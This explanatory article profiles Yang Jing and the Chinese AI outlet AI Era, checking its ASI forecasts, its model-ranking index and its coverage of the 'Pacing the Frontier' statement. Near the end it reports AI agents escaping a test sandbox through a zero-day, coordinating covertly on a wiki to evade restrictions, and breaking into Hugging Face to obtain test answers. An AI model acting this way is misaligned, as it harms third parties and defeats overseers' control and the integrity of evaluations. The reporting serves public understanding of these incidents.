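# Yang Jing and AI Era (新智元): how a Chinese media outlet covers AGI and AI risk

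## Who Yang Jing is and what AI Era does

Yang Jing (杨静) is the founder and chief executive of AI Era (新智元, Xinzhiyuan), a Chinese media outlet that covers artificial intelligence. It publishes mainly through a WeChat public account (公众号), a channel in China's main messaging app, and also holds conferences. Much of its work consists of translating, summarising and reframing research papers, company announcements and warnings from abroad, mostly in English, for Chinese readers. Readers who don't know English may see only AI Era's version of a text.

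Yang shares her name with an actress, several academics and Jing Yang, the Asia bureau chief at the American technology publication The Information. On the portal NetEase (网易), AI Era posted a report of its own eleventh anniversary, *新智元11周年官网上线* (2026) ("AI Era's website goes live on its 11th anniversary"), and NetEase's tags on it mistakenly point to the actress.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A program that beats every human chess player but can do nothing else does not count. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), the term AI Era now prefers, means an AI that far exceeds people. Neither term has an agreed test, so two people can look at the same system and disagree on whether it is AGI, and a date for ASI means little until whoever predicts it says what would count.

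Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that produces better AI. People build a system that can do part of the research, the system helps them build a more capable successor, and the successor does a larger part. If each round is quicker than the last, AI could advance much faster than human research, which usually takes years, and leave human intelligence far behind in an "intelligence explosion". The MIT physicist Max Tegmark described this possibility in a TED talk, excerpted in the study notes *Speaker:Max Tegmark*, and called it controversial.

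*从 AGI 到 ASI* ("From AGI to ASI"), a 2026 discussion note from ShanghaiTech University that draws on work by Google DeepMind, expects the change from AGI to ASI to come through a series of AI-driven breakthroughs over time rather than in a single moment. Computing power is compounding quickly, but data is running out, energy has physical limits, and abstract reasoning may also be a barrier. The dispute is over whether the gains from each round of breakthroughs will be enough to overcome these obstacles.

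AI Era illustrated the idea in its anniversary report with OpenAI's figure that the company's AI agents did the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day its research staff worked. The figure is good evidence that AI takes part in AI research, but it doesn't show whether each round is faster than the one before.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly. On the page for its podcast interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark helped found, describes the problem as fitting machine intelligence to human goals and values. The two senses differ because a system may do exactly what its developer wants and still harm everyone else.

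### Yang's career and the founding of the outlet

Accounts of Yang say little about her life before AI Era. China Daily's *Zhongguancun companies listed on the AI Oscar of AI World 2017* (2017) introduces her as founder and chief executive, then describes what she was launching that day. ITBear's *新智元十一周年* ("AI Era's eleventh anniversary"), a Chinese technology site's write-up from September 2026, does the same. Neither mentions her training, her earlier employers or how she came to artificial intelligence.

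AI Era dates its start to 7 September 2015. The Chinese name puts the character for intelligence (智) into the word for a new epoch (新纪元). The outlet's own explanation of why Yang founded it comes from *刚刚，新智元网站诞生* (2026) ("Just now, the AI Era website is born"), the article that launched its website. It describes 2015 as the lighting of a first candle of faith in AI, when ASI was still a distant myth. Because this anniversary article was written eleven years later, it is not the best evidence of what Yang had in mind at the time.

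Yang's statements from nearer the time are more practical. In 2017 she told China Daily that AI Era hoped to use the AI industry to advance traditional industry, and to connect companies in the two sectors quickly and directly.

People around Yang were already discussing superintelligence in 2016, though, if a book from that year is hers. Reports credit her with a book about humans and machines titled 新智元, and the library e-book supplier OverDrive (2025) lists a Chinese title that fits the description. Its blurb opens with the victory of Google's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol and notes that 2016 was the sixtieth year of artificial intelligence as a field. It says the book includes comments from nearly a hundred academics, engineers, executives and investors on subjects from smart cars and medicine to cognitive science, and covers Baidu's and iFlytek's "brain" projects from the inside.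 It ends with the question of where humanity will go in an age of superintelligence. With that many contributors, the book looks like an edited collection rather than one person's argument. The blurb mentions neither Yang nor AI Era, so the reports are the only evidence here that she was involved.

### How AI Era reaches readers and earns money

WeChat users who follow a public account receive its articles in the app. Readers share the ones they like in group chats or post them for their friends, so articles also reach people who don't follow the account. WeChat shows the number of reads at the foot of each article, but above 100,000 the public sees only "100,000+", while the account's owner can see the full figure. An outsider therefore can't tell an article with 110,000 reads from one with several million.

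Under this arrangement, newer articles push older ones out of view. AI Era acknowledged the problem in its launch article, which presents the new website as the first place where readers can search for and trace the "breaking" and "blockbuster" stories that had become hard to find on the public account. The outlet also posts its articles on NetEase, where people outside WeChat can find them.

Chinese technology outlets commonly earn money from advertising, articles that companies pay for, and events such as AI Era's conferences. These events can be large. Leiphone, another Chinese technology outlet, used its page *Global AI and Robotics Conference* (2016) to sell tickets to a two-day meeting in Shenzhen. The professional body CCF sponsored the meeting, which had sessions on AI, robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

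It is not clear how much each of these brings in for AI Era. China Daily and ITBear name no investors and give no revenue figures, but they do describe services that an outlet could charge for. In 2017 Yang launched a mini program, a small application that runs inside WeChat, where more than a hundred vetted experts posted ideas that ordinary users could read, comment on and share. Yang said it solved the problems that companies adopting AI had in finding the right technical knowledge and people, and in bringing together resources along the supply chain. In 2026, according to ITBear, AI Era offered industrial partners access to its data, invited young people at universities to help evaluate models, and promised readers that it would inscribe their names in its "city of light".

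AI Era reports on AI companies, gives them prizes and looks for partners among them. This gives it a reason to cover the industry favorably, but doesn't prove that any particular article is biased.

### The AI WORLD conferences

AI Era's main event in its early years was a conference called AI WORLD. The 2017 edition was held on 8 November at the China National Convention Center in Beijing, and China Daily reported that more than 2,000 people attended. The main feature was a set of prizes called the "AI Oscars", for the top ten people, rising stars, venture capital firms and innovations, among other categories. The winners included Baidu, iFlytek, SenseTime, Face++, Cambricon, Horizon Robotics and Toutiao. Speech Valley of China, an industrial base, also used the conference to publish an index of the country's AI industry, and the index had risen 44.23 per cent in a year.

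China Daily's article appeared on the newspaper's regional site and leads with the winners from one Beijing science park, so it reads more like publicity than reporting. It doesn't mention AI safety, but that is only weak evidence that the programme left the subject out, since an article celebrating local companies would be unlikely to discuss a panel about risk.

AI Era did plan to cover safety the following year. It scheduled AI WORLD 2018 for 20 September, again in Beijing, and announced Tegmark as a speaker a week beforehand. The notice survives in a machine-translated repost, *China's AI super server comes out* (2018). It introduces Tegmark as the founder of the Future of Life Institute and the author of *Life 3.0*, a book about the long-term future of AI. It says his talk would address how people can use AI without AI overpowering them, and how to face military AI and weapons that kill.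 The rest of the article covers an AI server and a report by the manufacturer Inspur and the research firm IDC on China's computing power, including how fast the country was buying such machines.

A notice shows only what the organisers planned. It does not establish that Tegmark gave the talk, or kept to those two subjects.

insideHPC's *A Chat on AI with MIT Professor Max Tegmark* (2018) reports a discussion between Tegmark and Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the Chinese software company Cheetah Mobile. Fu argued that Chinese companies could apply a proven technology at larger scale and more efficiently than others, but most of the key papers still came from people working outside China. This helps to explain why an outlet like AI Era, which quickly puts foreign research into Chinese, found readers. Fu's description fits less well now that the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

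### The anniversary events of 2025 and 2026

AI Era held a tenth-anniversary summit on 7 September 2025. It later said that it had named 2027 at the summit as the year AI would reach the critical point for ASI.

The eleventh-anniversary event took place a year later to the day, at the Regent hotel in Beijing. A screen behind Yang showed 117 days left until 2027. Yang spoke under four headings, which translate roughly as the countdown, the last battle, going home and the new world. AI Era's report introduces the speech with two texts that OpenAI had just published, one on how much agents had sped up the company's research and one by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on how poorly people understand the systems they are building. The report therefore framed the evening around the risks of AI, although Yang didn't name them in any of the four headings.

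The practical business of the night was the launch of a website, aiera.com.cn. The launch article asks readers to search for 新智元 in any browser, open the first result and bookmark it. It arranges the site in four layers by unit of time:

- **Seconds.** AI agents scan sources around the clock and list items from the past 72 hours. A second column covers the past 24 hours and is rebuilt every hour, and a third turns recurring signals from three days into pictures.
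- **Days.** This layer holds AI Era's own articles and videos, with a top ten ranked by reads over the past 30 days.
- **Weeks.** The layer's name is "ASI coordinates".
- **Years.** The layer's name is "ASI new world", which AI Era also uses for the site as a whole.

The site also has what AI Era calls a "singularity proximity index". ITBear reports that the index combines more than a dozen independent data sources and 29 second-level indicators, and is meant as a basis for judging models. ITBear does not say how AI Era weights the indicators, and without the weights nobody else can check the result.

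AI Era says that its hourly column no longer follows traffic alone, and that its algorithm traces how an event develops and checks what the people involved have said. But one layer down, the most prominent list ranks articles only by how many people opened them.

### Reach and rivals

Two figures for AI Era's reach circulated after the event, and both are best treated as its own claims. One is a 41.2 per cent share of "mainstream reading" in its field, and the other is 5.5 million reads for a single 2023 article. Both appear in an unsigned ITBear article that lists "the internet" as its source. ITBear published the article less than six hours after AI Era's own report, and it follows that report closely, including the two OpenAI texts and the 117 days.

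The 41.2 per cent share is harder to interpret than the 5.5 million reads, because ITBear does not say which outlets and platforms were counted, over what period, or by whom. AI Era could have 41.2 per cent of reads among a handful of WeChat accounts but a far smaller share of everything Chinese people read about AI. The 5.5 million figure is quite possible for an article that spread widely in the year after ChatGPT appeared. But WeChat stops showing exact counts at 100,000, so if the reads were on WeChat, only AI Era and WeChat could confirm the number. ITBear cites no independent measurement for either figure.

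The outlet's main rivals are Synced (机器之心) and QbitAI (量子位), which also cover AI in Chinese and use WeChat. Synced uses the vocabulary of superintelligence too. Its *AI能否独立开展科研* (2026) ("Can AI do research on its own?"), published less than two weeks before the anniversary, opens by placing the world just before the dawn of superintelligence, and then presents ASI-Bench, a test of how far AI can carry out research independently. The article also uses the image that AI Era chose as its anniversary theme, a ruler for measuring intelligence. Synced was reporting on a test by academic researchers, among them an assistant professor at Tsinghua University, while AI Era was launching its own index.

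## What Yang Jing has said about AGI and superintelligence

AI Era has published a great deal about superintelligence, but very little of it is in Yang's own words. The outlet usually writes as "we", including in its report of her main speech on the subject, on 7 September 2026. As founder and chief executive, Yang presumably agrees with what the company announces at its anniversary, but the wording may come from her editors. A sentence in these articles is therefore a statement by AI Era unless the article attributes it to her.

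### From 2015 to the forecast for 2027

In 2017, Yang spoke to China Daily about using AI to advance traditional industry. These are the clearest early remarks that are certainly hers, and they are not about AGI or danger. In *GPT-6来了，立摘ASI坐标系今日金牌* (2026) ("GPT-6 is here and takes today's gold on the ASI coordinates"), AI Era recalls that in its early days it was enough to write down what it saw.

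Yang's reaction to ChatGPT is harder to document. ITBear recounts the outlet's history from 2015 through AlphaGo's victory, the Transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models) and ChatGPT, but doesn't quote her on any of them.

The forecast for 2027 dates from the tenth-anniversary summit in September 2025. AI Era repeated it twice in September 2026, attributing it once to "we" and once to AI Era, so it is safest to call it the outlet's forecast. AI Era doesn't explain what it means by the "critical point" (临界点) in the forecast. The term could mean that the first superintelligent system will exist in 2027. It could also mean that progress will by then be fast enough to lead there without much more human help, which is a weaker claim and would need different evidence.

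A year later the outlet added that the world may not have reached ASI but has entered a period of extreme acceleration towards it. It also said that the singularity has arrived and called the current period the "ASI sprint". The wording is almost identical in the GPT-6 article of 4 September and in AI Era's report of the speech three days later. Either Yang used lines that her outlet had already published, or its writers added them to the report. In a heading in the GPT-6 article, the outlet went further and declared the singularity already past.

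Seventeen days after the 2025 summit, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, devoted his keynote at the company's annual conference in Hangzhou to ASI. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) called it the first time that a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea, and published the speech in English. Wu described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then assists them by using tools and writing code, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. The last stage requires AI to learn directly from raw data about the physical world instead of from people's summaries of it. Wu said that ASI would be used for curing diseases, developing new materials and interstellar travel, and that Alibaba would spend 380 billion yuan over three years working towards it. He gave no date for ASI, whereas AI Era gave one but said much less about the steps. He also didn't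 discuss the dangers, which AI Era writes about constantly. Both had a commercial interest in ASI, as Wu was presenting Alibaba's cloud as the infrastructure for it and by 2026 AI Era was offering a website to track its approach.

### The speech of 7 September 2026

The first of Yang's four headings, the countdown, refers to the clock showing 117 days to 2027, which AI Era calls the "critical year" for ASI. The figure includes both the day of the speech and 1 January. The clock runs out when 2027 begins, but the forecast covers the whole year, so it could not be shown wrong until the end of 2027.

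In AI Era's report, "the last battle" has four battlefields. ITBear describes contests that fit, though it doesn't number them. One is the race between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all released models in the first week of September. Another is China's position. ITBear says, without giving sources, that China has three open-source models among the top 15 in a global AI index, 70 per cent of the world's patent applications in generative AI, an AI programmer in the top two of a worldwide coding ranking, and half of the world's top AI talent. The patent figure doesn't measure how good the models are, and the talent figure is for 华人, people of Chinese descent, many of whom work for American companies.

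ITBear also reports a contest over who has the right to interpret ASI (ASI解释权). Chinese shoppers know the term 解释权 from the small print of promotions, where the seller reserves the final right to interpret the offer. Since ASI has no agreed test, the people whose definitions and rankings others adopt will strongly influence when the public believes it has arrived. But ITBear soon turns to the media business, reporting that platforms no longer bring outlets easy traffic, that expert writing has become scarce and valuable, and that AI Era leads its field with a 41.2 per cent share, which is AI Era's own figure.

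"Going home" was personal for Yang. According to the headline of AI Era's report, AI helped her find her grandmother's home on Jinbao Street, the Beijing street where the event took place. The report describes a search for roots buried for more than seventy years. "The new world" (新天地) is the name of the website. ITBear reports that AI Era wants to build a home for the AI community connected by love.

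### The three curves

AI Era says it chose 2027 because three "clocks" meet that year: how long AI agents can work alone, the interval between new frontier models, and recursive self-improvement. In the same part of the speech, it lists recent signs of acceleration, mostly from the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These include a rise from 7.8 to 99 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, where people average 48 per cent, and a drop from 75 to 40 minutes in the time taken to complete a computer task.

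Some of the list is unreliable. AI Era writes that AI cut a bound on the gaps between prime numbers from 246 to 186, and that the old bound had stood for eighty years, but mathematicians set the bound of 246 in 2014. The ARC-AGI-3 result also depends on the set-up. In the website's launch article, AI Era reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions and 99.9 per cent when it used its own memory framework.

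**Time horizons.** The figures for agents come from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes at a set success rate, usually 50 per cent. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Its time horizon at 80 per cent success would be much shorter.

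AI Era calls this measure "autonomous working time", which readers could mistake for how long an agent runs. METR's curve plots how long a person would need for the same task. The GPT-6 article cites a test in which the American company Ramp left Claude Fable 5.1 running for 38 hours, during which the model found and corrected mislabelled training data and ran six sets of experiments. Those 38 hours would not belong on METR's curve, because they are the model's running time, and a person might have needed three days or three weeks for the same job.

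METR reported in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that progress in 2024 looked faster. AI Era gives this older figure correctly. For the newer figure of three to five months, it cites METR's latest data without naming a publication or the period measured. A rate based on a short recent period draws on fewer models and is less certain than one based on six years. On 4 September, AI Era wrote that the doubling time "may" have fallen to three to five months, but on 7 September it dropped the "may" and put four months in the heading.

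The choice matters because the growth compounds. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The end of 2027 is about 16 months after the speech. AI Era gives no starting value, so the last column of the table assumes, for illustration, an initial horizon of eight hours and a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Growth in 16 months | Eight hours becomes |
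|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 40 times | about 320 hours, or 8 working weeks |
| 4 months | 16 times | 128 hours, or just over 3 weeks |
| 5 months | about 9 times | about 74 hours, or just under 2 weeks |
| 7 months | about 5 times | about 39 hours, or 1 week |

AI Era predicts that by the end of 2027 an AI will be able to complete on its own a project that takes a person several weeks. On these assumptions, that is a reasonable extrapolation if the length of the tasks an AI can complete doubles every three or four months. At the old rate of doubling every seven months, an AI would only be able to complete projects that take a person about a week.

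But one competent employee can do a project of several weeks, and ASI is usually defined as far more capable than that. AI Era never says what time horizon would count as ASI, and without one the curve can't give a year for its arrival. Yang Yanqing, writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in August 2026, gives a demanding definition, under which ASI must consistently outperform an organisation of tens of thousands of leading experts in almost every field of thought. If that means matching a year's work by 10,000 people, or about 20 million hours, then getting there from eight hours would take 21 doublings, which is more than five years even at three months each.

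That conversion is crude, and it may well be too pessimistic. Yang Yanqing points out that developers can copy a trained model millions of times and have the copies work together, so a large group of agents could outperform an organisation before any single agent had a time horizon of years. The same article also names obstacles that the curve leaves out. More computing power doesn't speed up physical experiments, and research tends to get harder once people have made the easy discoveries.

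**A new model every month.** AI Era says that frontier models used to appear every three to six months and now appear monthly, which would mean 15 more generations by the end of 2027. The count of months is correct, but it is unclear what counts as a generation. The releases AI Era cites include a small update (Claude Fable 5.1) and a cheaper model (Gemini 3.8 Flash) as well as GPT-6 Astra. Companies can release more often by making each step smaller, and more competitors will produce more launches in any month. The pace of releases also isn't separate evidence from METR's measurements, because METR measures the models that companies release. If frequent releases bring faster progress, METR's doubling time already includes the effect.

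Under the heading of recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI Era quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcoming the world to the AGI era. This is weak evidence, because it is a company's announcement about AGI on the day it launched a product, and it gives no rate at which AI is improving AI. AI Era reports better evidence elsewhere. It says that earlier models supervised Astra's training, and that Astra improved on the previous model, Sol, by more than Sol had improved on its predecessor. It also reports that the share of OpenAI staff directing four or more agents rose from about 30 to 70 per cent. These facts make it likely that AI is speeding up research at OpenAI, though two successive improvements are too few to establish a trend.

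The launch article also gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for an "automated AI researcher". On that schedule, OpenAI would not have the system that the strongest version of the RSI argument depends on until after 2027. A "critical point" in the weaker sense could still come in 2027, but the outlet's own evidence makes finished superintelligence that year look unlikely.

### The singularity proximity index

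If AI Era has an answer to what counts as ASI, it is probably in the outlet's index, which ITBear calls the "singularity proximity index" (奇点临近指数). Three days before the launch, AI Era described its "ASI coordinate system" with the same numbers of sources and indicators, so the two are very probably the same thing.

AI Era sorts the 29 indicators into seven dimensions: intelligence, reasoning, knowledge, coding, agents, economics and efficiency. It converts the results of different rankings to a common scale, using a formula it doesn't publish, and combines them into a total between 0 and 100. No source may contribute more than 15 per cent of the total. AI Era says such information is scattered across companies' price lists and public rankings such as LMArena, MathArena and SWE-bench.

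The site's daily board uses a different calculation, and AI Era explains it with the example of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 89.1 on the day of its release. The board covers only text models launched in the past seven days. Astra's score had four parts:

- **Capability** gave 47.5 points.
- **Attention** gave 22.6 points, with the number of WeChat articles and their reads both at the maximum.
- **Freshness** gave 10 points, because the model was new that day.
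- **Availability** gave 9 points, as ordinary users couldn't yet use it.

Attention and freshness together made up more than a third of the total score, and neither measures how capable a model is. They could easily change the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 84.9, only 4.2 points behind. AI Era lists its own WeChat articles from that day and the day before among the board's sources, and extracts information on capability from them. If its own articles and their reads also count towards attention, which is unclear from the description, AI Era can raise a model's score by writing about it.

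The description also has smaller gaps. AI Era says the board has five data sources but lists only four. It also says the board uses the same seven dimensions as the main system, but replaces efficiency with "ecosystem".

None of this would matter much in a guide to which new models are worth a look, and a daily digest of scattered rankings is useful for that. But the name implies that the score measures how near the singularity is. A total built from existing tests and prices compares models with one another, and a model that scored 100 would only have reached the top of AI Era's own scale. To measure how near the singularity is, AI Era would have to say which score corresponds to it.

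### Danger and regulation

AI Era's account of the speech gives danger a prominent place. Besides the essay by OpenAI's chief scientist about an "alien mind", the outlet cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-2 triples the speed of a laboratory's algorithmic progress by January 2027. AI Era says that Agent-2 escapes and develops goals of survival and replication. In the more cautious original, a fictional safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped and wanted to, but says that the tests don't show whether it would want to.

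AI Era compares this scenario to a real event. It reports that many of OpenAI's agents used a German programmers' wiki as a message board, where they discussed and tested ways around their restrictions without people noticing. It concludes that the events of the scenario are already happening. The comparison is fair with regard to evading restrictions, which is serious. But it would be a much bigger step for agents to copy themselves onto other people's servers to survive, and AI Era doesn't report that the agents on the wiki did so.

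The outlet also tends to treat AI's dangers as further proof that AI is advancing fast. When OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 to bring its safety work up to standard, AI Era commented that the braking was itself a signal. The same article quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that worry is justified and that cybersecurity will go badly wrong unless people act very urgently. AI Era doesn't discuss who should act or how, and in the next line it reports that GPT-6 got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws.

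ITBear reports no proposal from Yang for a law, a licence, a pause or an international agreement. The closest its account comes to a policy position is the hope, expressed in ITBear's words rather than hers, that AI Era's plans will promote the "healthy development" of artificial intelligence. "Healthy development" is a stock phrase in Chinese official and corporate writing.

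## How AI Era relays open letters and warnings about AI risk

AI Era also reports other people's proposals for dealing with AI risk. It covered "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. The statement is only a few short paragraphs long, so it is easy to compare with Chinese outlets' coverage of it.

Of two other AI Era articles from 2026, one covers the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face that preceded the statement, and the other mentions the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about AI for years. All three articles circulated on Chinese portals outside WeChat. They were chosen for their subjects rather than at random, and three articles are too few to establish a pattern for an outlet that publishes daily.

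### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the leading AI companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but the statement warns of a real risk that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. Society may then need more time to strengthen security and oversight. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The statement therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

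The signers are asking for much less than a pause. They want governments to have the means to slow AI research later, but they don't say when to use them or who would enforce a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explicitly says that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Chinese readers could learn the same from Nolan (2026) in Fortune's Chinese edition. *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* ("AI leaders call on the US government to regulate the pace of AI") explains that the signers weren't asking companies to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to didn't want to halt AI development altogether, but were worried about its direction.

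Some signers asked for more in personal comments beneath the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow down a "deadly race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

The American writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's request should be uncontroversial, because companies and governments may one day need to slow AI down, and without preparation they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The argument works even for people who doubt that automated research is close, as long as they think it is possible and that preparing would take few resources. It is less persuasive to anyone who fears that governments would misuse the tools.

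### A thousand people "force" AI to brake

AI Era reported in its headline that a thousand people were forcing AI to brake, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were leading the signing. The signers could not force anything. They asked a government for help because they thought their own companies couldn't slow down alone. "Brake" is also too strong, since they wanted someone to develop a way to slow AI down but left open whether to use it.

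The claim about OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to judge. Individuals, not companies, signed the statement. Hong Kong's The Standard reported in *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but OpenAI's Sam Altman did not. But a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 533 signers from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, together about 76 per cent of the 1,134 people who had signed by then.

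Both companies also publicly endorsed the statement. OpenAI's endorsement was conditional. It expected that AI development might accelerate so much that the world would have to control the pace. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The phrase "leading the signing" is therefore wrong about who signed, but it fairly conveys where the support came from.

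AI Era said that 80 per cent of signers gave their names. In akrolsmir's copy, 867 people gave their names and 267 were anonymous, so the true share that day was about 76 per cent.

English-language outlets overstated the request too. ABC7 ran a CNN story headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which turned a request for tools into a demand for a slowdown. AI Era may have taken the idea from coverage like this, though "force" goes further.

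It is also unclear whether AI Era wrote the headline, because sites that repost Chinese articles sometimes change the headlines. For example, the science portal ScienceNet reposted an article by the Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) about the same statement. The original headline was about regulating the pace of automated AI development, but ScienceNet's replacement mentioned only the signing of an open letter. ScienceNet printed the original headline at the foot of the page, but not every site does this.

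The signers asked for ways to monitor and slow automated research, not for an immediate slowdown, and this difference affects how readers judge what happened next. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than six weeks after the statement. Someone who believed that OpenAI's staff had demanded an immediate slowdown could reasonably conclude that the statement had failed or that its signers were hypocrites, but neither conclusion follows from what they signed. A fairer test is whether governments have begun to develop ways to monitor and slow this research.

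### The same statement in other Chinese outlets

The plainest account was a single paragraph that Yicai published on the morning of 29 July, Lü Qian's (2026) *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制* ("Over a thousand AI practitioners ask the US government to support international cooperation and set up an AI 'brake'"). Lü wrote that the signers were "requesting" help, and kept the point that countries as well as companies feel unable to slow down alone. This matters to Chinese readers because it makes the problem one between China and the United States as well as between American companies. Lü's only slip was to translate the statement's title as "taking control of frontier technology", although "pacing" is about speed. Lü reported no criticism.

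The Paper's article, by Zhang Jing, is the most accurate of the longer ones. Zhang told readers that the signers weren't explicitly asking governments or companies to slow or pause AI, but wanted the option to be available if needed. Zhang also showed that people who support the principle differ on how to apply it. Amodei wants an independent agency, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, that could test frontier models and block dangerous ones. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would begin with voluntary reviews in the 30 days before a release and make approval compulsory later. But Zhang, like Lü, didn't quote anyone who opposed the idea.

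Readers had to go to two articles from WeChat accounts, reposted by the business and technology site Huxiu (虎嗅), to find opposition. Both had headlines at least as dramatic as AI Era's. The account 01Founder called its article *刚刚，来自Anthropic和OpenAI的1100名研究员联合起来向全人类发出了警告。* (2026) ("Just now, 1,100 researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI united to warn all humanity"), and gave one part the subheading "They want to press the pause button". The article nevertheless makes the serious objection that licences, tests and international rules would make frontier models more expensive to develop, which the largest companies could most easily afford. A slowdown could therefore protect the companies whose employees were asking for one.

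01Founder replied that the statement came from individuals at several companies rather than from an organised lobbying campaign, and that they had made a specific claim about automated research. Altman's remark that OpenAI helped with the wording weakens the first point. The second is better, because a commercial motive doesn't make the claim false.

The other account, Xi Xiaoyao Tech (夕小瑶科技说), wrote *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) ("Over 1,100 OpenAI and Anthropic employees jointly demand that AI brake"). The number is wrong, since only about 860 of the signers worked for those two companies. The article is more careful than its title, and one subheading translates as "First build the brake, then discuss whether to use it". It translates the whole statement but leaves the words "automated AI development" out of the final request. Readers of the translation could think the signers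 wanted tools to slow all frontier AI, when the original request concerns the automation of AI research.

Xi Xiaoyao Tech then devotes a section to the critics. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an article on the day of the statement arguing that it was dangerous to think only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. His own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the statement. A think-tank scholar objected that companies were free to slow themselves down but should not ask the government to restrain everyone else. A commenter on the forum Hacker News noted that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just reached the top of the rankings, and suspected that the American companies wanted to change the rules because they were about to lose.

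That suspicion is obviously of interest in China, but the timing has another explanation. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week earlier, and Hassabis had proposed an international regulator a week before that. OpenAI had also just joined Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and dozens of other companies in signing a letter defending open-weight models, which makes it less likely that the aim is to suppress them.

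The least reliable of these accounts came from the technology site IT168. Zhong Junbo (2026), in *全球超千名AI从业者联名请求美国支持AI安全国际合作，呼吁建立"刹车"机制* ("Over a thousand AI practitioners ask the US to support international cooperation on AI safety"), wrongly credited the signers with proposing a framework that included a cross-border warning system, shared safety tests, and a mechanism for every party to act once AI crossed a dangerous threshold. These measures might be sensible ways to meet the request, but readers would think the signers had already agreed on them.

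AI Era's headline therefore differed from the others only in degree. Dramatic headlines are also a poor guide to an article's content. The two Huxiu articles have them, yet include objections that the sober reports in Yicai and The Paper omit. Many readers see only the headlines in their WeChat feeds, so they miss these objections.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had relaxed some of the safeguards that normally make them refuse. It ran the models in an isolated environment, where they could install software only through an internal server. According to 01Founder, the models found a "zero-day" (a flaw unknown to the software's makers) in that server and used it to reach a machine with internet access. The models inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold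 the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and further flaws, and took the answers from a database.

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had already traced the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents that carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but hadn't known whose model the system used.

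AI Era returned to the subject on 27 August in *突发：OpenAI首次公开入侵Hugging Face完整报告* (2026) ("Breaking: OpenAI publishes full report on Hugging Face intrusion for the first time"). The article opens with about 1,200 agents that escaped their isolation, set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and called themselves a "swarm". About 700 of them then took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) gives the same figures for both agent totals. AI Era did not need to exaggerate here to make the opening alarming.

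Describing the agents as a "swarm" that organises itself and breaks out can mislead readers about their motives, because it sounds like a group that wants to be free. 01Founder had warned its readers against this idea a month earlier, explaining that OpenAI had found no wish to escape human control, only an extreme focus on a narrow goal. METR's findings also complicate the July accounts, because it concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. Both explanations are worrying, since an AI system that will break into another company's servers for a test score is dangerous even without any desire for freedom.

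AI Era wrote that OpenAI had "directly suspended training" in August, which is partly right. According to Huxiu's summary of OpenAI's announcements, the pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, on the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. On 18 August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest reinforcement learning experiments until smaller ones had shown that the new safeguards worked. "Suspended training" sounds like a halt to all training, but readers who had heard only of a two-week pause would have underestimated how long the largest experiments were stopped.

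### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The word "brake" had a history by 2026, as earlier letters had asked for much more than tools.

| Date | Organiser | Request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make it a global priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI |
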